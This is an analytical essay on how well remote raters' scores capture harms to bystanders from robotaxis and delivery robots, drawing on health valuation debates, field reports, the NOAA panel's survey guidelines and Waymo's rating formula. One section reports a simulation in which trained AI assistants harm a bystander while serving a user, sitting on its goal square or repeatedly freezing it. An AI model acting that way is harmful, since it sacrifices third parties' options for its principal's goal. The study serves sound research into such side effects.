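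Surrogates make mistakes partly because they bring in their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. Some errors may also come from different attitudes to risk. A husband can know how his wife feels about disability and still misjudge how much risk of it she would accept.

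The right answer in these tests is whatever patients say about an imagined coma, which is a weak standard of comparison. The tests also measure how well people predict a choice, not how well they predict how good or bad a life would be. But doctors turn to relatives because the patient can't answer. The woman on the street can answer, so a developer that relies on somebody else's guess needs a different justification.

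### Whose values should count

One argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for a tax-funded health service, so it should have a say in what the service provides. Another treats the service as insurance. People buy insurance before they know what will happen to them, so the relevant values are those they hold while healthy. Some economists add that people who don't know which illness they will have are more impartial than patients, who want their own treatment funded.

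The argument for using patients' own valuations is that patients know what the illness is like. Standard welfare economics also treats each person as the authority on their own well-being, which favours asking the people who stand to gain or lose.

Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are probably the more accurate source, though the case is not conclusive. One of them had earlier helped to produce a set of values based on experience. They object that the argument about taxpayers only addresses who should decide how to spend the money, and a person can be entitled to decide that without knowing how bad an illness is. This seems right, but knowing how bad an illness is does not entitle patients to set the budget either.

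The insurance argument is stronger, but it doesn't require ignorance about the illness. Someone buying insurance doesn't know whether she will go blind, but she would want to know what life is like for blind people before deciding how much cover to buy. Afschin Gandjour even defended the use of patients' values with a version of the veil of ignorance, the idea of choosing without knowing who you will be.

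One objection to using patients' valuations is that they may be self-interested. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients usually rate their own health higher than the public does, which makes treatments that would improve it look less worthwhile. This answers the objection for cures, but not for treatments that prolong life, which look more worthwhile when patients rate their health highly.

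Of the arguments for using the public's valuations, only impartiality applies to a remote rater. His taxes don't pay for the street and he will never live there, so he is not insuring himself against anything. A random sample of the city's residents would have a better claim to weigh noise against cheap rides, because they share the costs and any of their streets could be affected next.

### Informing the public, and what agencies do

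One compromise is to tell the public what patients report before asking for its valuations. In 1996 an influential US panel on cost-effectiveness recommended asking "a representative sample of fully informed members of the community". Respondents might hear patients describe what they lost and how they adapted before saying how many years of life they would give up for better health.

Helgesson and colleagues doubt that more information would be enough, because they expect healthy people to go on focusing on the loss. The organisers would also have to choose which patients to present, and a cheerful wheelchair athlete would produce different answers from somebody who rarely leaves home. If respondents copied the patients' values, there would be no point in asking them. Matthijs Versteegh and Werner Brouwer, in *Patient and general public preferences for health states* (2016), suggest that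 agencies could require separate results based on the public's values and on patients' values. Comparing them would show whether the decision depends on whose values are used, though not whose are right.

National agencies differ in whose valuations they use. Helgesson and colleagues report that Sweden's agency for drug and dental benefits, in guidelines from 2003 and 2017, prefers values from people who have the condition. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, requires values from a representative sample of the UK public.

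NICE asks patients to describe their own health instead, on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression, with five levels for each. A "value set" based on the public's answers then turns each description into a number. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest one, based on interviews with 1,200 adults who each valued ten states by time trade-off. The interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 possible states, and the researchers estimated the rest with a statistical model. The worst state is valued at −0.567, which means the public considers it worse than being dead.

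NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) shows how much these values affect estimates of cost-effectiveness. Researchers recalculated 39 past funding decisions with the new values. Non-cancer medicines that improved life without extending it, including treatments for migraine and psoriasis, produced a median of 37 per cent fewer QALYs than under the old values, which raised their cost per QALY by 59 per cent. The cost per QALY of cancer medicines fell by 12 per cent. The patients and medicines were the same, and the differences came from a newer questionnaire, better methods and the answers of a different generation of outsiders.

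The 59 per cent figure is based on only 11 results, and NICE does not expect patients to lose much access to treatment. But NICE accepts in its *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026) that the change is likely to disproportionately harm some disabled people. It plans to brief its committees about this and remind them that they can be flexible. Writing for the drug industry's trade association, Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values. The association warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. Its members would lose sales if that happened.

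### Getting used to something unjust

Adaptation is also the main objection to relying on patients' valuations. The wheelchair athlete has found a new way to get what he wanted, and the higher value he gives his health reflects a real gain. But Helgesson and colleagues also list patients who deny how ill they are, have forgotten what full health was like, or have stopped expecting much. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people have come to want only what they can get. Their standard example is the happy slave, who prefers slavery to freedom but still has an interest in being free.

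Whether such a preference is a mistake depends on what a state of health includes. If it includes only how life feels to the patient, a contented patient cannot be wrong about it. If it also includes what she is able to do, she can lose an opportunity without missing it, and a healthy outsider may notice the loss.

Suppose the woman on the street scores the cars at −6 per week when they first arrive and at −1 per week a year later. She may have learned to sleep through the engines, in which case most of the harm has gone. Or she may have stopped letting her son play outside and no longer think of the pavement as somewhere a child could play. Her score would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody has to ask what the family used to do on the street but no longer does, and why.

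The operator can't treat her second score as permission, either. If it had no right to take the pavement from her son, her getting used to the loss did not give it that right. A rule that counted only current distress would reward an operator for continuing until residents stopped complaining.

The impartial spectator's distance helps him see that something may be missing. He might notice that no children play on the street, especially if he can compare footage from before the cars arrived. But he cannot tell from the footage whether the children are afraid, have grown up or are at school, so he still needs to ask the residents.

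## Field observation of bystanders to deployed systems

Reporters and researchers have asked people on streets with driverless taxis and delivery robots what it is like to live with them. None of them also paid remote raters to score the same events, so there is no correlation to compare with those for chatbots. Bystanders' accounts can still be compared with what a ten-second clip of the same moment would show. A clip can miss a harm that builds up over many small events, continues after the clip ends, depends on where the system is, or falls on someone unusually vulnerable.

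### Repetition

In May 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis began parking between trips outside Chuck Hudson's house in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighborhood. He estimated that they came six to twelve times a day, sometimes at one or two in the morning. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026), their headlights shone through his windows and he could hear their reversing alerts in his bedroom.

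A clip of any one visit would show a car pulling in slowly and stopping, and a contractor could fairly rate it six out of seven. By Hudson's estimate, there would be 180 to 360 such clips in thirty days, each deserving the same rating. This is much like the hypothetical idling car, which looked worse only when someone counted the whole night.

An operator's logs normally record where and when a car stops, so a developer could tell raters how often its cars had used the same kerb. Raters would still not know how much harm this did, which differed even among neighbours. Ruchi Jain mainly minded losing parking spaces, which were already scarce because air travellers leave their cars there. Stephanie Herrera was not bothered, because the cars were usually "in and out". Waymo replied that parking between trips reduces congestion and saves energy, and that studies show it cuts the miles its cars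 drive empty. If so, the practice reduces traffic for people elsewhere in the city by increasing it for Hudson. His complaint and the company's statement include no comparison of these two effects.

CarPro's *Wacky Waymo Adventures* relays an NBC News report that dozens of empty Waymo cars circled one Atlanta neighbourhood on more than one occasion because of a routing problem. Each car may still have been driving well.

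Small courtesies can add up in the same way. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, followed delivery robots for a week at each of two sites in Seoul. They waited near the docking station, walked with a robot on its delivery, took notes on everyone it encountered, and interviewed people along the route. One site was a central district with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, and the other was a quieter area of offices and homes on the outskirts. Robots had operated at both for more than a year, so the novelty had worn off.

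At both sites, people consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved to avoid anyone. When a person blocked its path, a robot sounded a car horn or played a woman's voice asking people to let it pass. It made no sound for other obstacles, such as a banner, a delivery box, a dog or another robot.

Pedestrians nearly always step aside for the robots, but this only becomes clear after watching many encounters, because in a single clip it looks like ordinary good manners. Stepping aside doesn't show that people minded, and those who spent their working day on the street were mostly not bothered by the robots. Cheon and Shin wrote the paper to introduce their method. They call the findings partial and give no count of who gave way.

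### Duration and time of day

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Somebody had to retrieve the car by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

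Forty minutes of footage makes 240 ten-second clips, nearly all of which would show a stationary car. A contractor could reasonably score the first clip well, since a car should stop when it can't detect whether a junction is safe. The same score would be wrong for the last clip, even though the two may look identical. Averaging the scores would hide the length of the wait, and the patient waiting for the ambulance would not appear in any of the clips.

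Waymo tried to prevent a similar problem at the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026. It sent an employee to the emergency operations centre, agreed to limit where passengers could hail its cars, and had a team ready to take manual control of any that got stuck (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). Traffic broke down anyway, and KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that a member of the city's Board of Supervisors asked the company to explain.

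The time of day a clip was recorded matters, as well as its length. In Seoul, office workers on their way to lunch complained that the robot was "just in the way on the sidewalk", but some of them patted it on the way back. The robot also stopped and honked in the lunchtime crowds but moved smoothly at quieter times.

Suppose half of all encounters with a robot happen in one lunch hour of its seven-hour day. A developer who samples clips evenly across the day will take only a seventh of the clips from that hour, so the average rating will mostly reflect how the robot behaves when few people are around. Sampling in proportion to the number of people nearby would correct this, if the robot's sensors count them accurately.

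### Place

In March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin reportedly got stuck during a U-turn near the scene of a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance until police moved the car. A rater who saw only the view through the windscreen might not know that the ambulance was there, and so might mistake the incident for a minor nuisance.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, published in June 2026, that collected such cases. CNN's reporters reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars had allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, obstructed emergency crews or driven into floodwater. San Francisco residents described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. One cyclist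 is suing over brain and spinal injuries she says she suffered when she collided with Waymo cars blocking a bike lane.

CNN's use of social media videos shows that recordings can reveal harm to bystanders. A pedestrian filming from the crossing records how close a car came and who had to jump back, which the car's own cameras may show poorly or not at all. But people film what looks wrong to them, so these videos would help a developer find kinds of harm but not estimate how common they are.

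City governments have mostly responded by asking for more say over where the cars go. A resolution put before the Los Angeles City Council (2026) in April cited obstructed traffic and interference with emergency crews. San Diego's council took up the matter in September, after driverless taxis made headlines for impeding first responders (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). It voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how such cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, 2026, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*). The resolution also backed a federal bill on coordination between driverless car companies and emergency services. Local transport officials were still asking for more control in November, after a ban on Waymo cars on California freeways and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push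 for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

### People with more to lose

In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, about delivery robots. All 15 worried about competing with robots for space on the pavement. Ten described what they might have to do if a robot didn't make way, such as backing up, taking another route or going onto the grass. One pointed out that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass, and another wondered whether she could get back onto the pavement.

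The researchers showed two ways for a robot to respond to someone coming towards it: steering round the person at a safe distance, or stopping to let them pass. Three participants objected that the robot might stop in the path of their wheelchair. They would then have to steer round it, which takes effort and precision in a manual chair. A contractor would probably see stopping as considerate, which it is for most people on foot.

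These interviews were held by video call using pictures and video, so participants were largely imagining the robots, much as healthy people imagine an illness when asked to value it from a description. They did, however, know from experience what it is like to use a narrow pavement in a wheelchair. Eighty per cent were interested in using delivery robots themselves, so they were not simply hostile to the technology.

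Han and colleagues also cite a real encounter, in which a robot stopped on a dropped kerb, the small ramp between road and pavement, and left a wheelchair user in the road. A ramp blocked for a few seconds hardly matters to someone who can step over the kerb, but she needed it to get off the road. After she described this online, the company briefly took the robot out of service. Other people accused her of "whining", because no car had hit her. Her critics judged from a distance by the same rule as a contractor who gives six out of seven to any clip without a collision.

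### A simulation of lost options

Several of these people lost an option, such as using a ramp or parking near home. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how an AI assistant might take away options without anyone intending it. They used a computer simulation with no real people or robots. On a five-by-five grid, a user and a bystander each try to reach a series of goal squares, and an assistant helps the user by moving boxes that block the way.

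The researchers measure how far the bystander's own moves affect what happens next, and call this empowerment. Technically it is the mutual information between a series of moves and the situation that follows, here three steps later. For a single step, suppose a bystander picks at random among four moves. If each leads to a different square, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If boxes block two of the moves, it falls to 1.5 bits, and if they block all four, it is zero. The loss to the bystander is then

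disempowerment = empowerment with a random assistant − empowerment with the trained assistant,

added up over the run, with later steps counting for less. Yang and colleagues tested assistants with four sets of abilities, each on 100 random layouts. They trained each kind of assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to guess the user's goal and help reach it. The bystander was worse off than with the random assistant in these shares of layouts:

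| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's guessed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal square. Others repeatedly froze the bystander when it moved near the user. The two training methods produced statistically significant differences only in the last two rows, where the assistant had the most power.

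Training an assistant to increase the empowerment of both the user and the bystander helped the bystander in 52 per cent of the layouts where it had previously lost empowerment, and made no significant difference to it in the rest. But the user did worse, and the researchers had no principled way to decide how much weight to give each.

The percentages count layouts and do not measure how much the bystander lost in each. The comparison with a random assistant also makes some results look worse than they are. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. A random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so doing nothing counts as disempowerment. Empowerment is also not the same as welfare. A car that wakes Hudson at two in the morning disrupts his sleep without removing any of his options, while someone who never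 drives is no worse off when a parking space disappears. The simulation shows that an assistant can hurt one person by serving another, without intending to, but its percentages do not estimate how often this happens on real streets.

### Crashes that do not happen

Bystanders also benefit if driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Raters can't see this benefit either, because no clip shows the collisions that human drivers would have caused. Waymo reports about a thirteenfold (92 per cent) reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, and more than 170 million miles of driving (AutoConnectedCar, *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries*, 2026). The company's later figure is similar, at 95 per cent fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). *Robotaxis in Phoenix have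 the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports a study that also found robotaxis safer than human drivers.

These overall figures combine pedestrians and cyclists with passengers and other drivers, so they don't show how much of the benefit goes to bystanders, though it would be surprising if none did. If the thirteenfold figure held on one street and driverless cars replaced all the human drivers there, traffic could grow thirteenfold before the expected number of serious crashes returned to its old level. But if driverless cars were added without replacing any human drivers, the street would become slightly more dangerous, however well they drove.

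The cars may also do worse in some places than an average over all roads suggests. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal officials are investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a child outside a primary school in Santa Monica. One crash can't show that the overall rate is wrong, but it is a reason to want separate figures for streets near schools.

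Any fair account of the cars' effect on bystanders has to include their safety benefit, which could outweigh many noisy nights if it is large enough. But that benefit wouldn't show that the noise is necessary. Waymo stopped parking on Hudson's block, and nothing suggests that its cars became more likely to crash as a result.

### People who walk past

Most people who come across a robot neither help it nor complain about it. To find out why, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) staged a breakdown on a university campus in Sydney for *Peek into the 'White-Box'*. Their robot looked like a delivery robot and had an "on delivery" sign, but researchers steered it remotely. It stopped in front of a puddle with leaves in it and flipped open a pair of binocular-like lenses. Anyone who bent down to look saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help.

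In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups stepped in 29 times. Most told the robot it could go on, a few cleared the path, and two pushed it. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people passed, or roughly 450 for each intervention.

The researchers interviewed 24 people who had engaged with the robot and 21 who had noticed it but walked on. On video, those 21 behaved in much the same way, looking at the robot and then leaving. Nine had not realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood it was in difficulty but left it alone, mostly because it belonged to somebody else or because they felt unqualified. One said it would have been rude to touch it. A contractor watching the video would probably have labelled all 21 as indifferent.

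Observers could misread even a visible reaction. One passer-by kept looking around while a companion dealt with the robot. In an interview, the passer-by said they had thought somebody was testing the robot and had been looking for the person in charge.

Thirteen of the people who engaged described the experience positively, and some called it fun or interesting. But they had chosen to stop, and had probably met the robot only once. Someone who has to rescue a delivery robot every morning on the way to work might feel differently.

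### What complaints can measure

A resident who doesn't complain about driverless cars is as hard to interpret as a pedestrian who walks past one. She may not mind the cars, she may not know whom to call, or she may have given up and moved her son's bed to the back of the house. Her silence isn't consent, because in most cases nobody asked her permission.

Hudson knew to complain to Waymo and his city councillor, and he kept at it until the company stopped parking on his block. Other nearby streets were still affected when he spoke to ABC7 Los Angeles, although the councillor said Waymo had agreed to stop the practice throughout Westchester.

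The number of complaints a city should expect from a street is

households affected × chance that an affected household complains.

The size of a household's loss affects the number of complaints only by changing how likely the household is to complain, which also depends on free time, language and confidence in officials. Suppose that on one street ten households each lose 1 point a week and half of them complain. On another, forty households each lose 5 points a week and one in twenty complains. The city receives five complaints from the first street, which loses 10 points in total, and two from the second, which loses 200. If it starts with the street that complained more, it will start with the one that was harmed less. A health service would make the same mistake if it sent doctors to the Indian states that reported the most illness.

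CNN's collection of incidents has the same weakness, since the cases came to light because somebody reported, filmed or sued over them. Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, but this comparison also leaves out a lot. The cars outside Hudson's house were parked between rides, and a ride that is uneventful for the passenger can still wake the neighbors.

Some people who speak about the cars or robots have other interests at stake. KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026) reports that two councillors appeared with transport workers and labour leaders before San Diego's vote, and that their statement stressed the thousands of residents who earn a living as drivers. Lost earnings harm people who never chose the technology, but a vote partly about jobs is poor evidence of how much the cars disturb people on their street. In Seoul,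 a café owner who had encouraged neighbouring shops to join the delivery service had business ties with the robot company before the robots arrived.

Field interviews reduce the selection problem but don't remove it. A delivery rider in Seoul sent Cheon and Shin away because he took them for missionaries, and talked to them only after they explained who they were. In Sydney, five people declined an interview or cut it short. A robot in the way probably inconveniences people in a hurry the most, and they are also the least likely to stop and talk about it.

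Cities could collect better information. Arizona lawmakers proposed that companies report near misses to regulators, but the bill failed. A March 2026 letter published by the City of San Diego (2026) asked for an annual report to the council on disability access complaints, and for regular audits of the service and its safety for older and disabled people. The audits matter more because an auditor can look for problems that nobody has reported.

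Complaints are still a good way to discover that a kind of harm exists, since one credible resident is enough to establish it. A contractor scoring unconnected clips could not have discovered that the cars kept returning to Hudson's house. To learn how common the harm is and how much it matters, researchers would have to survey a random sample of households, including those on streets where no one has complained.

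## The expert panel's guidelines applied to a driving-rating protocol

Developers have no accepted rules for checking whether remote raters can speak for bystanders. Survey economists have had guidelines for contingent valuation surveys since January 1993, when a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow told the US ocean agency, NOAA, how to run them and when to distrust them. Many of the panel's reasons apply to raters too, and Waymo has published a rating protocol in enough detail to check against them.

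### A starting point

NOAA had to decide whether surveys could give reliable information about lost passive-use value. Arrow and colleagues concluded that a survey that follows their guidelines is reliable enough to be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". They compared its reliability with that of market research on new products and of other damage estimates that courts accept.

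The panel called the survey's total a starting point, meaning that no court should simply award it. The panel expected the company to argue that respondents would have offered less if they had thought harder about other unspoiled coasts. The public authorities would reply that their choices had already been cautious throughout, and a judge or jury would decide. The panel did not think any mechanical formula could correct the answers.

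A developer that trains a car on ratings has no such second stage. Once the reward model has learned the scores, they shape how the car drives, and the woman at the kerb cannot argue that they are too high. Ratings used this way need to be more reliable than a survey used only as a starting point for argument.

### The guidelines and the reasons for them

The panel was strict because researchers can rarely check a passive-use value against people's behavior. It wanted researchers to choose respondents at random so that the result would describe the population, not just the people easiest to reach. It estimated that 1,000 random respondents give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on one yes-or-no question. If a survey splits them among five prices, 200 people vote at each, and the margin grows to about 7 points.

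People who refuse to take part can distort the result, and so can researchers who discard odd answers. The panel warned that researchers who discard too many may be left with "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts". It also distrusted postal surveys, partly because people can read the questions first and reply only if they feel strongly.

Respondents need an accurate description of what they are valuing, and they have to believe it. If an interviewer says that a river will recover from a spill in two years, but the respondent thinks officials always understate the damage, he will value a worse spill than the one in the survey. The panel wanted researchers to test photographs with particular care, because a dramatic picture can affect people more than the rest of the interview. It criticised the Alaska survey for not doing so.

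Just before the vote, the interviewer should remind people of similar places that the spill did not damage and of what else they could do with the money. A household might be willing to pay a $50 tax to prevent one spill, but it could not pay $50 for every environmental programme someone might propose.

The question should be a vote on a fixed tax. Voters are familiar with this kind of question, and someone who would not pay the tax has no strategic reason to vote "yes". If people can name any sum, they can name a huge one to make a point without having to pay it. People may still say "yes" to please the interviewer, so the panel suggested testing the use of a sealed ballot box.

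Because real voters can abstain, the panel wanted a "no answer" option, with a follow-up question about why the person chose it. Respondents might find the two choices equally good, need more time, want someone else to decide, or be bored. The panel also wanted people who voted to give their reasons, since someone who votes "no" because the oil company ought to pay may still value the coast highly.

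The panel advised researchers to choose the option that tends to give a lower value when a design choice is unclear. It called this conservative design, and meant it to offset people's tendency to overstate what they would pay.

The panel also thought some of the arithmetic was too hard for respondents. The harm from a spill changes from year to year as the coast recovers, and few people can add up such a series in their heads. The panel proposed asking respondents to value one year of damage and leaving the rest to technical experts. The same approach would suit the car that idles forty times a night. A rater could judge one stop, and the developer could work out the night's total from its logs and from what residents say about repeated stops.

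### The burden of proof

The panel put the burden of proof on the people who design a survey. They have to show, through pilot tests or other experiments, that it avoids the known problems. The panel would call a survey's findings unreliable if the survey had any one of these faults:

1. Many people refused to take part or to answer the valuation question.
2. The answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage.
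3. Respondents did not understand the task.
4. Respondents did not believe that the damaged area would fully recover.
5. Nobody asked people to explain their votes, or the explanations did not refer to the programme's cost or value.

Designers can't meet this burden just by collecting a full set of answers. As the panel noted, many people answer survey questions without apparent difficulty even when they don't understand them well.

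To lighten the burden, the panel proposed a set of standard spills. The government would first value a few oil spills, real or invented, ranging from small to large. A jury of experts could set these values, using full surveys as part of the evidence. Later surveys could then ask easier questions, such as whether respondents would pay more to prevent a given spill than to prevent Standard Spill A, or whether its value is between those of B and C and, if so, which it is closer to. The panel took the idea from market research, where surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand.

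### What later economists changed

*Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) reported the first survey that followed the guidelines and included a formal scope test. The Los Angeles survey on DDT, with 1,857 interviews about the full damage and 953 about a smaller version, passed the test. Carson and colleagues accepted that one pass did not prove such surveys valid in general.

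By 2011 economists had produced at least 7,500 stated preference studies, and many reviewers still judged new ones by the 1993 guidelines. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, proposed new recommendations to bring them up to date. The main changes were:

| | 1993 panel | 2017 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How to reach people | Usually face to face; telephone has some advantages | No single best method; internet surveys can work, telephone needs caution |
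| Payment or compensation | Ask what people would pay | Choose according to the case |
| "No answer" option | Always offer it | Not always necessary |
| Referendum | Always use one | Use one where a public vote is plausible |
| Judging validity | One serious fault can be enough to reject a survey | Weigh several kinds of evidence |

The panel's caution about telephone interviews is practical, since an interviewer can't show anyone a map over the phone. The "no answer" option matters less than the panel thought, because people who would choose it mostly vote "no" when it isn't offered.

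Johnston and colleagues also put more weight on whether respondents believe their answers have consequences. They say researchers should sample the people whose welfare the change would affect and test the questions on members of the same population, usually in at least four to six focus groups. Students in a class are not a safe substitute. They advise against asking people to rank options, partly because a ranking doesn't necessarily show whether people would pay for any of them. A reward model trained on comparisons has a similar gap, because its scores have no natural zero.

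Several of these recommendations help people who run surveys, as the twelve authors do. Three of the authors had worked on the government's survey after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But the advice to weigh several tests is sound, because a survey can fail one test for an innocent reason or pass it by luck.

### The Deepwater Horizon survey

In 2010 an accident at a BP well released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The public bodies responsible for the Gulf's natural resources commissioned a survey, and its designers spent more than three years on it. Nearly 150 interviewers visited a random sample of homes across the mainland United States in 2013 and 2014 and completed 3,656 interviews.

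A letter on US Department of Commerce letterhead first told each household that the study mattered for policy. The interviewer then described the spill, said that another would happen within fifteen years, and explained a programme that would prevent the damage. Each respondent voted on the programme at one of five prices, payable as a one-time tax. One version of the survey described oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The other added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The share who voted in favour was:

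| One-time tax | $15 | $65 | $135 | $265 | $435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set of injuries | 52.2% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Larger set of injuries | 57.7% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the tax rose, and at every price more people voted to prevent the larger set. The researchers then estimated a lower bound on the average household's value. A simple way to do this is to count a household that would accept $65 but refuse $135 as $65. The difference between the shares at two neighbouring prices shows how many households fall between them. For the larger set, this gives

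$15 × 0.089 + $65 × 0.108 + $135 × 0.034 + $265 × 0.065 + $435 × 0.281 = $152.

The published figure is $153, and multiplying it by 112.6 million households gives $17.2 billion. The method is conservative, as the panel wanted, but four fifths of the $152 comes from the 28 per cent who accepted the highest tax. The total therefore depends heavily on whether those people would really have paid $435.

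The value of preventing the smaller set was $136. The $17 difference is less than twice its standard error, but the pattern at all five prices makes chance an unlikely explanation. As in the Los Angeles survey, the larger version added different kinds of harm rather than more of the same kind. The response rate was 48 per cent, against 75 per cent for the Alaska survey. The researchers posted a questionnaire to homes where nobody had given an interview, to learn about the people they had missed, and about half replied.

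BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The reasoning behind the settlement is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey influenced it.

### How Waymo's raters score a path

Waymo's protocol comes from a dataset for testing systems that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe 4,021 scenes, each 20 seconds long. Waymo chose them because they are difficult and rare, with such things as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. Scenes like these make up less than 0.03 per cent of its driving. The rating has three steps:

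1. A rater watches the whole scene, finds the earliest moment at which the critical event is visible, and writes down why they chose it.
2. Software proposes up to 64 paths that the car could take over the next five seconds and narrows them down, usually to fewer than twelve. Raters pick three, at least one of which must be good driving.
3. Trained raters give each path ten points and take some off for every fault.

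| Criterion | Examples of faults | Points off |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Unnecessary, sudden or overcautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitation, or overreacting to distant road users | 1 |

The deductions add up. If a path has several faults at once, raters may take off more at their own discretion.

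This is a much better basis for judgment than the ten-second clip the contractor scored. The criteria are explicit, so two raters who disagree can find out where. The written reasons let someone else check whether a rater understood the scene. Raters can also move back and forth in time and see what other road users did next, so they don't have to guess whether a pedestrian stepped out.

Xu and colleagues designed the protocol, which is part of a research benchmark, to tell good driving from bad in difficult scenes, not to measure bystanders' welfare. They don't describe how Waymo trains its commercial cars. The protocol is worth checking against the panel's rules because it is a careful, published example of remote rating that other developers may copy.

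### From three ratings to a benchmark score

The raters score only three paths per scene, and a new system may plan a different one. The Rater Feedback Score estimates what the new path deserves from how close it comes to the rated ones. For each rated path, the formula is

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0).

Here s is the raters' score, and d is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise gaps between the two paths, after each gap is divided by a permitted distance. If d is 1 or less, the new path gets the full score, and above 1 the score falls quickly. The score is calculated from the car's position after three seconds and again after five, each time using the best result from the three rated paths. The final score is the average of these two results, with a minimum of 4.

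The permitted distance depends on speed. At 11 metres per second (about 40 kilometres an hour) or more, it is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise after five. Below 1.4 metres per second these distances are half as large, and between those two speeds they rise steadily.

Suppose a car drives down the resident's street at 6.2 metres per second, or about 22 kilometres an hour. The permitted distances are then three quarters of the full ones, which is 0.75 metres sideways after three seconds. The raters have given 10 to a path that keeps well clear of the woman at the kerb, and the other two rated paths are too far away to count. A new system plans a path that is 0.9 metres closer to her after three seconds but joins the rated path by the fifth. After three seconds d is 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, and the score is

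10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3.

After five seconds the score is 10, so the final score is about 8.2.

If the new path had come only 0.7 metres closer to her, it would have scored a perfect 10, as would a path 0.7 metres further away, because the formula doesn't use the direction of the gap. Direction may not matter when a car steers round a box on an empty road, but a car passing 0.7 metres closer may frighten a woman holding a child's hand at the kerb when an ordinary pass would not.

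The minimum score of 4 hides differences between bad paths. A plan that follows a path the raters scored 1 gets a 4, and so does a harmless plan that is far from all three rated paths.

Xu and colleagues tested the score by adding features that should improve a driving system, such as more cameras. The average score rose from 7.14 to 7.39, as they expected. Johnston and colleagues would call this evidence of construct validity, meaning that results agree with what theory or experience predicts. The increase is not evidence that people in the scenes would agree with the scores.

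The weaknesses matter more once researchers train on the score. At least one entrant, Poutine, used it as the reward in reinforcement learning and reached 7.986. AutoVLA, a similar system whose reward was closeness to the recorded drive, reached 7.556, though the two also differed in their training data. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135; the previous best published score was 8.079. The gain of 0.056 equals avoiding one minor fault in about every 18 scenes. Researchers competing over margins this small have little to gain on this benchmark from giving pedestrians more room than the formula requires.

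### One near miss for two needless brakings

The fixed deductions imply relative weights for different people's interests. Before any discretionary deduction, one safety fault lowers the score as much as two needless brakings, or as much as one needless braking and one hesitation if raters count each criterion only once per path. The fixed deduction is the same however many people the car endangers, so a near miss with one pedestrian and a near miss with ten both bring the score down to 8.

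Suppose that a near miss lowers each pedestrian's welfare by 20 points, and each needless braking lowers the only passenger's welfare by 1 point. A path that narrowly misses ten pedestrians does 200 points of harm, and a path that brakes twice for no reason does 2. If neither has any other fault, both score 8. The scope tests checked whether people ignore the size of a harm, but under this protocol even a rater who noticed all ten pedestrians would have to take off the same two points.

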